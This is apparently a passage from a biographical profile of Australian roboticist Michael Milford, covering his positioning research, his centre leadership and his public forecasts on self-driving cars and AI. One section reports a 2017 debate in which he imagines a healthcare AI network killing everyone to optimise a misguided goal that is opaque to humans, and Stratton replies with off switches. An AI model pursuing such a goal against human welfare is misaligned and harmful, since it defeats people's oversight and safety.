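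The software was better at detecting lane markings. On fairly straight sections it was right 75 per cent of the time by day and 85 per cent at night, but it performed poorly at intersections. The researchers tested whether it could find traffic lights, but not whether it could tell red from green. On arterial roads it found about 68 per cent of the lights, but it misidentified railway signals and service station displays as traffic lights.

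Darkness reduced accuracy most when the car estimated its position from camera images. The estimate was within ten metres for 95 per cent of daytime frames but only 55 per cent at night. With the laser scanner, it was within one metre for 72 to 80 per cent of frames, with little difference between day and night.

According to the study's advice to road managers, vehicles with laser scanners and detailed maps would need few physical changes to the roads, while vehicles without them would probably need more uniform signs, better lighting and lane markings through intersections. The research was for planning, not deployment, but the state continued its pilot programme with ZOE2, a prototype that could drive itself under defined conditions. iMOVE's *Safely deploying automated vehicles on Australian roads* includes a later recommendation that regulators restrict where automated vehicles may operate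 if supporting technologies such as accurate maps are unavailable.

### The QUT Centre for Robotics

QUT formed its Centre for Robotics in January 2020, building on more than ten years of investment in the field. *Robotics, AI and Autonomy*, Milford's slides for a talk to an army audience, lists more than 100 members, including 16 chief investigators, 19 associate investigators and over 50 research students. The university had committed to the centre for an initial four years, with an option to continue.

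The centre has five research programmes. Milford leads the one on perception and localisation, which studies how robots and autonomous vehicles make maps and keep track of their position. The others cover physical interaction, visual learning, decision and control, and human-robot interaction.

Two projects in Milford's slides show the range of the work. One is a six-university study of navigation in animals and robots, involving MIT and Boston University, with up to A$15 million from Australian and American defence research agencies. It was one of 24 successful bids out of 295. The other, with the defence company Rheinmetall, involves software to determine whether a driverless ground vehicle can cross the terrain ahead. The software has to recognise materials such as mud, water and sand, and combine that information with the shape of the ground.

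Milford's title at the centre has changed several times. QUT called him deputy director in 2020, when it announced the road study's results. He is acting director in the army slides, which are undated but cite a 2020 conference. He then shared the directorship with Peter Corke, formerly director of the Centre of Excellence for Robotic Vision. *Peter Corke*, an April 2023 news item from the QUT Centre for Robotics, calls Corke joint director, and Milford has the same title on his page at the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering.

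Corke was director or co-director until 2023 and left full-time university service in January 2024, according to QUT's *Distinguished Emeritus Professor Peter Corke*. QUT (2025) called Milford the centre's director in September 2025, and his current staff profile also gives him that title. In July 2026, *Excited, Terrified* (Della Bosca, 2026), a trade article on construction technology, still called him joint director. This was probably an old title, because QUT's *Chief Investigators* lists Milford as director and Niko Sünderhauf as his deputy, with no second director. Milford's colleague Jonathan Roberts, not Milford himself, directs the humanoid robot hub that received funding in October 2026.

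Milford told Della Bosca that his hardest continuing decision as a leader was how to balance long-term culture against short-term performance. He said that good culture should lead to good performance, but that the benefits usually take years to appear.

### The Laureate Fellowship

In 2018 Milford told Balinski that he wanted to return to fundamental research but could only get money for it from overseas. The US Air Force was then supporting his work on data compression inspired by the way one brain cell can represent many places. In 2021 the Australian Research Council awarded him an Australian Laureate Fellowship for fundamental and applied research.

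The Australian Research Council awards at most 17 Laureate Fellowships a year. Milford's runs from 2022 to 2027 and is worth A$2,716,041, according to the council's *2021 Laureate Profile*. QUT added about A$680,000. The money supports four postdoctoral researchers, eight PhD students and 25 honours students.

The argument for the project is that Australia depends on GPS satellites that other countries own. The council's summary calls this reliance "increasingly risky", especially for defence. A camera-based alternative would avoid this problem but would need stored images of an area, which may be out of date.

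QUT's *Re-Evolving Nature's Best Positioning Systems for People and Their Machines* describes four research programmes. The first combines the best-understood parts of navigation in several species, including humans, other mammals and insects, whereas RatSLAM started from the rat alone. The second aims to build neural networks small enough for people to inspect and verify. In the third, researchers study what a robot needs to know about a place besides its coordinates, such as how it changes and what it is used for. The fourth concerns ways to share positions without compromising privacy or security.

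In March 2025 the team won a further A$483,934 from Australia's Economic Accelerator, a commercialisation programme, to develop its Local Positioning System. QUT says the technology resulted from the fellowship.

### When to trust a match

Milford's group now regularly studies self-diagnosis, a positioning system's ability to detect that its own estimate is unfit for use. In 2022, Milford, Carson and Ford published a method for predicting the reliability of visual position estimates.

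In *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition*, Rajani, Milford and Fischer (2026) addressed the related problem of setting the similarity score above which a system accepts a match. Engineers usually choose this threshold by hand for one environment, and it may not suit another. The fellowship supported the work.

The new method transfers the threshold's rank among the scores instead of its value. Suppose a threshold of 0.80 excludes every false match in a test area with known answers, and is higher than 99.9 per cent of all scores there. At dusk the scores are lower, and 0.71 is higher than 99.9 per cent of them, so the system uses 0.71 as its threshold.

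In practice, the program does this many times. For each new image, it finds the test images whose scores, sorted from highest to lowest, form the most similar pattern. It calculates the best threshold for each group of test images, converts each threshold to a rank and takes the median of the ranks, giving more weight to groups that resemble the new images more closely.

The researchers tried the method with seven image descriptors on five datasets, one of which they used for two pairs of seasons. The first tenth of the new images served as the test area. They divided the rest into short segments and counted how often the system reached 100 per cent precision, with no false matches. They also measured recall, and counted it as zero for any segment that missed the precision target. The comparison was with an earlier method by Schubert, Neubert and Protzel, which assumes that most scores follow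 a normal distribution. These are the averages over the seven descriptors:

| Dataset | Segments at full precision, earlier method | Segments at full precision, new method | Recall, earlier method | Recall, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trails, dry day and dusk | 29.4% | 76.7% | 20% | 48% |
| Oxford, rain and dusk | 22.3% | 35.0% | 15% | 18% |
| Pittsburgh streets | 29.5% | 58.9% | 30% | 33% |
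| Nordland, winter and summer | 14.1% | 19.8% | 8% | 11% |
| Nordland, autumn and summer | 53.7% | 51.9% | 42% | 46% |
| Streets in several cities | 3.7% | 53.1% | 4% | 19% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a segment has four images on the mountain trails but 111 in the last dataset, and a longer segment gives the system more chances to make a mistake. Within each row, the new method has the higher average recall, and in all but one row it meets the precision target more often.

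The new method sometimes does worse than the earlier one. When a descriptor called SALAD matched summer images of Nordland to a winter map, the new method met the target in 22.7 per cent of segments and the earlier one in 36.4 per cent. Rajani and colleagues explain that their method sets the threshold close to the point where false matches begin, so a small error lets some through. This happens more easily when a descriptor gives right and wrong matches similar scores.

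The gains are substantial, but a robot using this method would still often accept a false match. Even MegaLoc, the best descriptor on the winter map, met the target in only 39 of 88 segments, and the robot could not tell which ones. Rajani and colleagues therefore say their method is not strictly introspection, their term for self-diagnosis. It chooses a better threshold for a whole stretch of road, but a robot would need another check to detect that a particular position was wrong.

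### Honours, mentoring and education

Milford received the Batterham Medal from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) in June 2019. The medal goes to an early-career engineer who has earned substantial recognition from peers or industry in the previous five years. ATSE's *Winners of the Batterham Medal for Engineering Excellence* praises his team for turning ideas from neuroscience into rugged technology "being trialled in real-world commercial applications". The academy elected him a fellow in 2022, and its biography of him from that time emphasises his work on visual place recognition and positioning systems for industry and government.

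By November 2023, other researchers had cited his work 13,182 times, according to QUT. His h-index was 50, meaning 50 of his papers had at least 50 citations each. QUT also says he has led or co-led projects worth more than A$48 million, a total that includes team grants as well as his own fellowships.

In September 2025 Milford won a Eureka Prize from the Australian Museum for mentoring researchers. The nomination included many testimonials from people who said he had changed their lives or careers. Milford said that experienced researchers suffer from self-doubt more than people remember, and that the testimonials had reassured him. He also offers career advice to a wider audience through *Hacking Academia*, a video and podcast series.

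His current doctoral students work on subjects including underwater cameras, grass pollen and the attention of drivers in automated cars. His QUT profile lists a selection of ten projects, and he is the principal supervisor of two and an associate supervisor of eight. Keeping such researchers in Australia has been difficult. In 2018 Milford counted about 20 recent alumni of the QUT laboratory who were leaving for research or industry jobs overseas, and wrote that few researchers were coming back.

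Milford has also written educational books since he was 18, when he produced a mathematics textbook after his first-year university exams. He later realised that most of his buyers were already confident enough to seek help. His company, Math Thrills, tries to reach other students by putting mathematics into young adult fiction and lessons based on films. It began school trials in 2015, and Milford now has more than 20 titles, including children's guides to AI and autonomous vehicles.

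## Public views on AI and self-driving cars

Milford gave about 50 public talks in 2018. When Balinski asked him that year why he had stayed in Australia and in a university, he first mentioned the need for impartial, evidence-based advice on disruptive technologies. He argued that university experts can say things that people in companies and governments cannot. He called himself "an extremely cynical idealist", meaning that he is an idealist but pragmatic about how he pursues his ideals.

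Milford was not fully independent, since his research partners at the time included Caterpillar and Queensland's transport department. But he was not selling self-driving cars, which made it easier for him to say in public that they were not ready.

### Takeover, jobs and driverless fleets

Milford had already spoken about the long-term dangers of AI. Early in 2017 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, suggested that people might avoid becoming irrelevant by merging with machines. Milford doubted this in *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, an essay for The Conversation. He wrote that a human brain might help at first by making judgements that depend on context, but that there would be less reason to include a person as the machines improved. He similarly expected automation to create some jobs at first and later remove them.

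He also asked how far a person could trust such an implant. It might, for example, scan faces for an airport security guard. Changing a picture by less than one per cent can make some systems mistake a person for a bicycle, and a criminal could exploit that weakness. The implant would also have to work out which of the guard's thoughts to ignore, because people have unconscious biases.

In July 2017 Milford debated Peter Stratton, a researcher at the University of Queensland, in the Queensland Brain Institute's *What is the future of AI?* Asked whether machines would take over, Milford said this was unlikely in the near future but possible. He was not very worried about killer cyborgs, because they would take a long time to develop and people would have several chances to stop. He was concerned about software that people started using before they understood it.

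Milford gave an example from healthcare, where hospitals would be under great pressure to adopt an AI system early if there were good evidence that it would save thousands of lives a year. In a scenario he called far-fetched but not impossible, a worldwide AI network then kills everyone to optimise "some misguided performance goal", and people cannot see how it makes its decisions. AI researchers call the problem of giving a system the right goals "alignment", though Milford did not use the term here.

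Stratton thought such an accident was impossible. He argued that humans are dangerous because they evolved to compete, whereas engineers can give a machine any motivation they like and add a hidden off switch. He considered these safeguards trivial to build and worried only about people who might deliberately leave them out.

This does not fully answer Milford, because his scenario could occur without any hostile motive if nobody noticed a badly chosen goal in time to use the switch. But he did not explain how a healthcare network would get the means to kill everyone, so his example illustrates a kind of failure without showing that it is likely.

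Stratton expected most jobs to be safe for several generations, but Milford thought a significant fraction would be under threat within a decade, depending on how easy they were to automate. He thought a good robot plumber was unlikely soon, but that parts of the construction industry might change radically. He added that machines would not need much emotional skill to compete, because the comparison was often with a bored hospitality worker rather than a psychologist.

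Milford again expected faster change than Stratton on self-driving cars. Stratton believed it would be a long time before cars could do without a licensed driver ready to take over. Milford saw no real reason why fully autonomous ride-sharing fleets could not operate in affluent city centres within ten years.

He was more guarded in an interview with iMOVE during the road study that began in 2018. He said existing methods had become very good, but further refinement might never make them 99.999 per cent reliable. He did not say what the percentage measured, and the unit makes a large difference. One failure in 100,000 kilometres would mean about one in several years of ordinary driving, while one in 100,000 seconds would mean about one every 28 hours at the wheel.

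Milford told iMOVE that solving the core technical problems would be harder than managing a mix of human and automated drivers. He also thought that work on autonomous vehicles offered the best chance of major advances in AI, because driving is a limited task but still rich and complex.

### Maps and timing

In April 2021 Milford, by then acting director of the QUT Centre for Robotics, said that widespread use of autonomous vehicles was "some time away" and that the immediate task was to prepare maps, infrastructure and regulations (QUT, 2021). Keeping maps up to date was a major challenge everywhere. European mapping products also needed changes before they could recognise some Australian signs.

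Milford considered positioning systems good enough most of the time but arguably not yet in heavy rain or tunnels. An accurate map can make such a failure worse. If the system wrongly places the car on a parallel street, the car will use the wrong section of the map and may plan for a speed limit or traffic lights that are not there.

Milford proposed that governments, map companies and possibly vehicles on the road share information about changes such as roadworks. He thought they could have a working prototype within two years if they started at once. He also wanted governments to have meaningful involvement or oversight, because detailed maps raise questions about data and privacy.

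### The Army talk

Milford's slides for an Australian Army audience, "Moving Beyond The Hype to a Deeper Understanding", are undated but carry the name of a conference, Future Technologies of War. The Cove (2021), the Army's professional education website, held that conference in Brisbane on 23 June 2021.

Milford argued that progress is usually slow where the laws of physics limit it, and gave batteries, robot hands and walking as examples. One Boston Dynamics robot in the slides ran for half an hour and probably cost at least six figures. Better robot hands also take longer to roll out than better software, which a programmer can copy to thousands of machines overnight, because each hand has to be built.

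Milford was more optimistic about AI. His rule of thumb was that, with enough effort and money, developers could match or surpass human performance on most constrained tasks, provided they had enough representative training data and a definition of ideal performance. Reading speed signs comes close to meeting both conditions, because engineers can photograph many signs and each has one correct reading. Driving through a crowd is much harder. People behave in too many ways for any collection of examples to cover, and a car that always waits for everyone may never move. Milford said engineers could already build a completely safe autonomous vehicle, but that it would be unusable.

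He then drew a technology's performance as a line rising over time and marked the points at which it becomes good enough to make money. Voice recognition reached one such point when phones could send speech to a distant computer, and another when they could process it themselves. For autonomous vehicles, he placed limited use in ports and logistics at the first point and mines at the second, with slow delivery vehicles as a possible third. A port or mine can keep most people away from the machines, so a vehicle can be useful there long before it can handle a city street.

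On Milford's chart, widespread passenger robotaxis start to earn money only when they are close to perfect. Companies were spending enormous sums to reach that point, but experts disagreed about how to get there and even about how far away it was. Self-driving vehicles in ports and mines can earn money to fund improvements along the way, but if Milford's chart is right, a robotaxi company depends on investors until its cars are nearly perfect.

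Some people hoped to close the gap with what Milford called "crutches", such as better roads, wireless connections or a remote operator who takes over when a car is in trouble. He thought these would solve only some of the remaining problems. A remote operator, for example, is of little use if the car fails to detect that it needs help.

Milford urged his audience to see through the hype without dismissing everything, and to avoid fixed beliefs, for example that AI would "never be like a human" or would solve everything. Even the hype cycle, in which excitement collapses and then gradually recovers, is based on the assumption that the technology will eventually succeed. He advised them to keep a range of possible futures in mind and update it regularly.

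He also warned against senior people, including professors, who had not kept up with the technology and did not know their own limits. This qualifies his 2018 argument for university experts, who may be impartial but out of date.

### Knowing when a position is wrong

One slide asked the audience to choose between two positioning systems. System 1 is fit for use 99.9 per cent of the time but cannot detect its own failures. System 2 is fit for use only 99 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its failures. For every 10,000 position estimates, the results are:

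| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for use | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Unfit, and the system detects it | 0 | 99 |
| Unfit, and the system does not detect it | 10 | 1 |

System 1 therefore misleads its user 0.1 per cent of the time and System 2 only 0.01 per cent. However, System 2 is also known to be unavailable another 0.99 per cent of the time, a drawback that the slide left out.

Choosing System 2 means accepting 99 interruptions to avoid nine hidden errors. That is worthwhile if a hidden error does more than 11 times as much harm as an interruption. This assumes that System 2 never rejects a good estimate. If it rejected one per cent of them, there would be another 99 interruptions and the threshold would rise to 22 times.

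A mining truck is a good candidate for System 2 if it can stop safely, because a short delay does far less harm than hitting a wall or a person. A robot vacuum cleaner would probably do better with System 1, since a wrong turn does little harm and frequent stops would be annoying. A car on a motorway is a harder case because stopping there is dangerous. It could use odometry to get through a gap of a second or two, but not if all 99 interruptions came in a row in one long tunnel. Milford acknowledged that System 2 is hard to create.

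### How the forecasts have turned out

Milford's 2017 prediction about driverless fleets in wealthy cities was correct. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. This does not settle his later claim that robotaxis must be nearly perfect before they become profitable, because investors can fund a loss-making service for years. Milford's chart had no dates, so its timing cannot be tested.

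Milford's April 2021 forecast about widespread use has held up in Australia so far. In a question-and-answer session for Queensland school students during the pandemic, published by Inspiring QLD, he called unpredictability the biggest challenge for robots in the real world and gave the example of a person in a chicken suit jumping out near a car. Zheng (2026), a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland, reported in July on a 100-day road test of a self-driving car in which most incidents occurred in everyday situations, not rare ones. That supports Milford's caution about timing but suggests that he put too much weight on rare events.

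Zheng wants governments and carmakers to deal with the repeatable problems by making roads friendlier to autonomous vehicles, partly through ordinary maintenance. Milford would call this a crutch, but it is a sensible one if the same problems recur. It would do less to help a car predict what a pedestrian will do. In July 2026 the hosts of the car industry podcast Autoline After Hours also cited construction zones and flooded roads as difficulties, in *Legacy Automakers Are Not Ready For An Autonomous Future*. Milford had mentioned roadworks and heavy rain five years earlier.

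The hardware forecast has been partly right so far. Walking robots have become much cheaper, and in 2024 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a humanoid robot for about US$16,000. Useful robot hands have taken longer to develop. At a public forum in March 2025, the roboticist Sue Keay said that robots were still a long way from putting on the washing or picking up Lego, according to QUT (2025).

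Milford's rule of thumb about AI now looks too modest, because ChatGPT can help with many tasks for which nobody wrote down an ideal answer in advance. The rule is not strictly wrong, since it describes when AI can succeed without ruling out success elsewhere, but it did little to prepare his audience for systems like ChatGPT. His hope that autonomous vehicles would produce the biggest advances in AI has held up less well, as ChatGPT came from training on text.

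### After ChatGPT

In September 2021, while promoting a children's book about self-driving cars, Milford said that significant hurdles remained but that his own children might never need to drive (QUT, 2021). Yet when a Queensland teenager had asked him whether it was still worth learning to drive, he had told her that she definitely should.

In a later podcast, *Hype and the Autonomous Vehicle, with Michael Milford*, he and the host, Zoe Eather, discussed a more grounded approach to developing autonomous vehicles. In April 2022 he talked to The King Review about whether governments should spend billions on roads when driverless cars might change how people use them. In June 2025 he was the guest on *Driving Change*, an episode of the podcast The Random Sample about where driverless cars stood "after all that excitement", according to its published description.

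Robots had meanwhile become more popular. At the March 2025 forum, Milford recalled that four years earlier much of the public had ridiculed them as glorified puppets. Then ChatGPT arrived, and a robot could appear to hold a sophisticated conversation "without doing anything differently". Such demonstrations can mislead, because a robot that talks well may be no better at picking things up.

He told the forum that he was captivated by the idea of intelligent robots, including humanoid ones, that work alongside people rather than replace them. This describes what he would like to see, so it does not contradict his 2017 expectation that machines would threaten many jobs.

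In July 2026 Milford told Della Bosca that he was "incredibly excited" and "absolutely terrified" by AI. He said it kept him up at night and got him up in the morning. He called the emergence of ChatGPT the most significant shift of the past five years and a momentous change for humanity. He thought people had only begun to discover what it meant.

His tone changed after ChatGPT. Around 2018 he told iMOVE that autonomous vehicles excited him most, and that society would have a reasonable amount of control over how new technologies unfolded. By 2026 he was speaking more emotionally, and about AI in general. The fear was not new, since he had described a possible AI catastrophe in 2017. In his interview with Della Bosca, he did not say exactly what terrified him, estimate the risk of extinction, or propose rules for advanced AI. His 2021 call for government oversight concerned maps and the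 data in them.

Milford's 2026 TEDxQUT talk was titled "What Experts Aren't Telling You About AI". According to QUT, the organisers promised a "balanced, optimistic guide" to uncertainty and constant change.

His practical advice remained cautious. A visit to a commercial building site had shown him how complex construction is and why outsiders often underestimate it. In 2017 he had thought that parts of the industry might change radically, but he now told Della Bosca that technologists arrive with supposedly revolutionary solutions and then discover how hard meaningful progress is. He said that adding AI to existing ways of working would bring limited benefits, and that real integration would require substantial and perhaps uncomfortable changes.

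He therefore defended the "fast follower", an organisation that lets others try a technology first and adopts it soon afterwards. Software changes much faster than buildings and roads, so a city that commits too early may have to live with the mistake for decades. A follower avoids some of that risk, but only if the pioneer's experience applies to its own conditions. Milford's example of European maps that could not recognise Australian signs shows that it does not always apply, and Australians would then still have to do some of the testing themselves.
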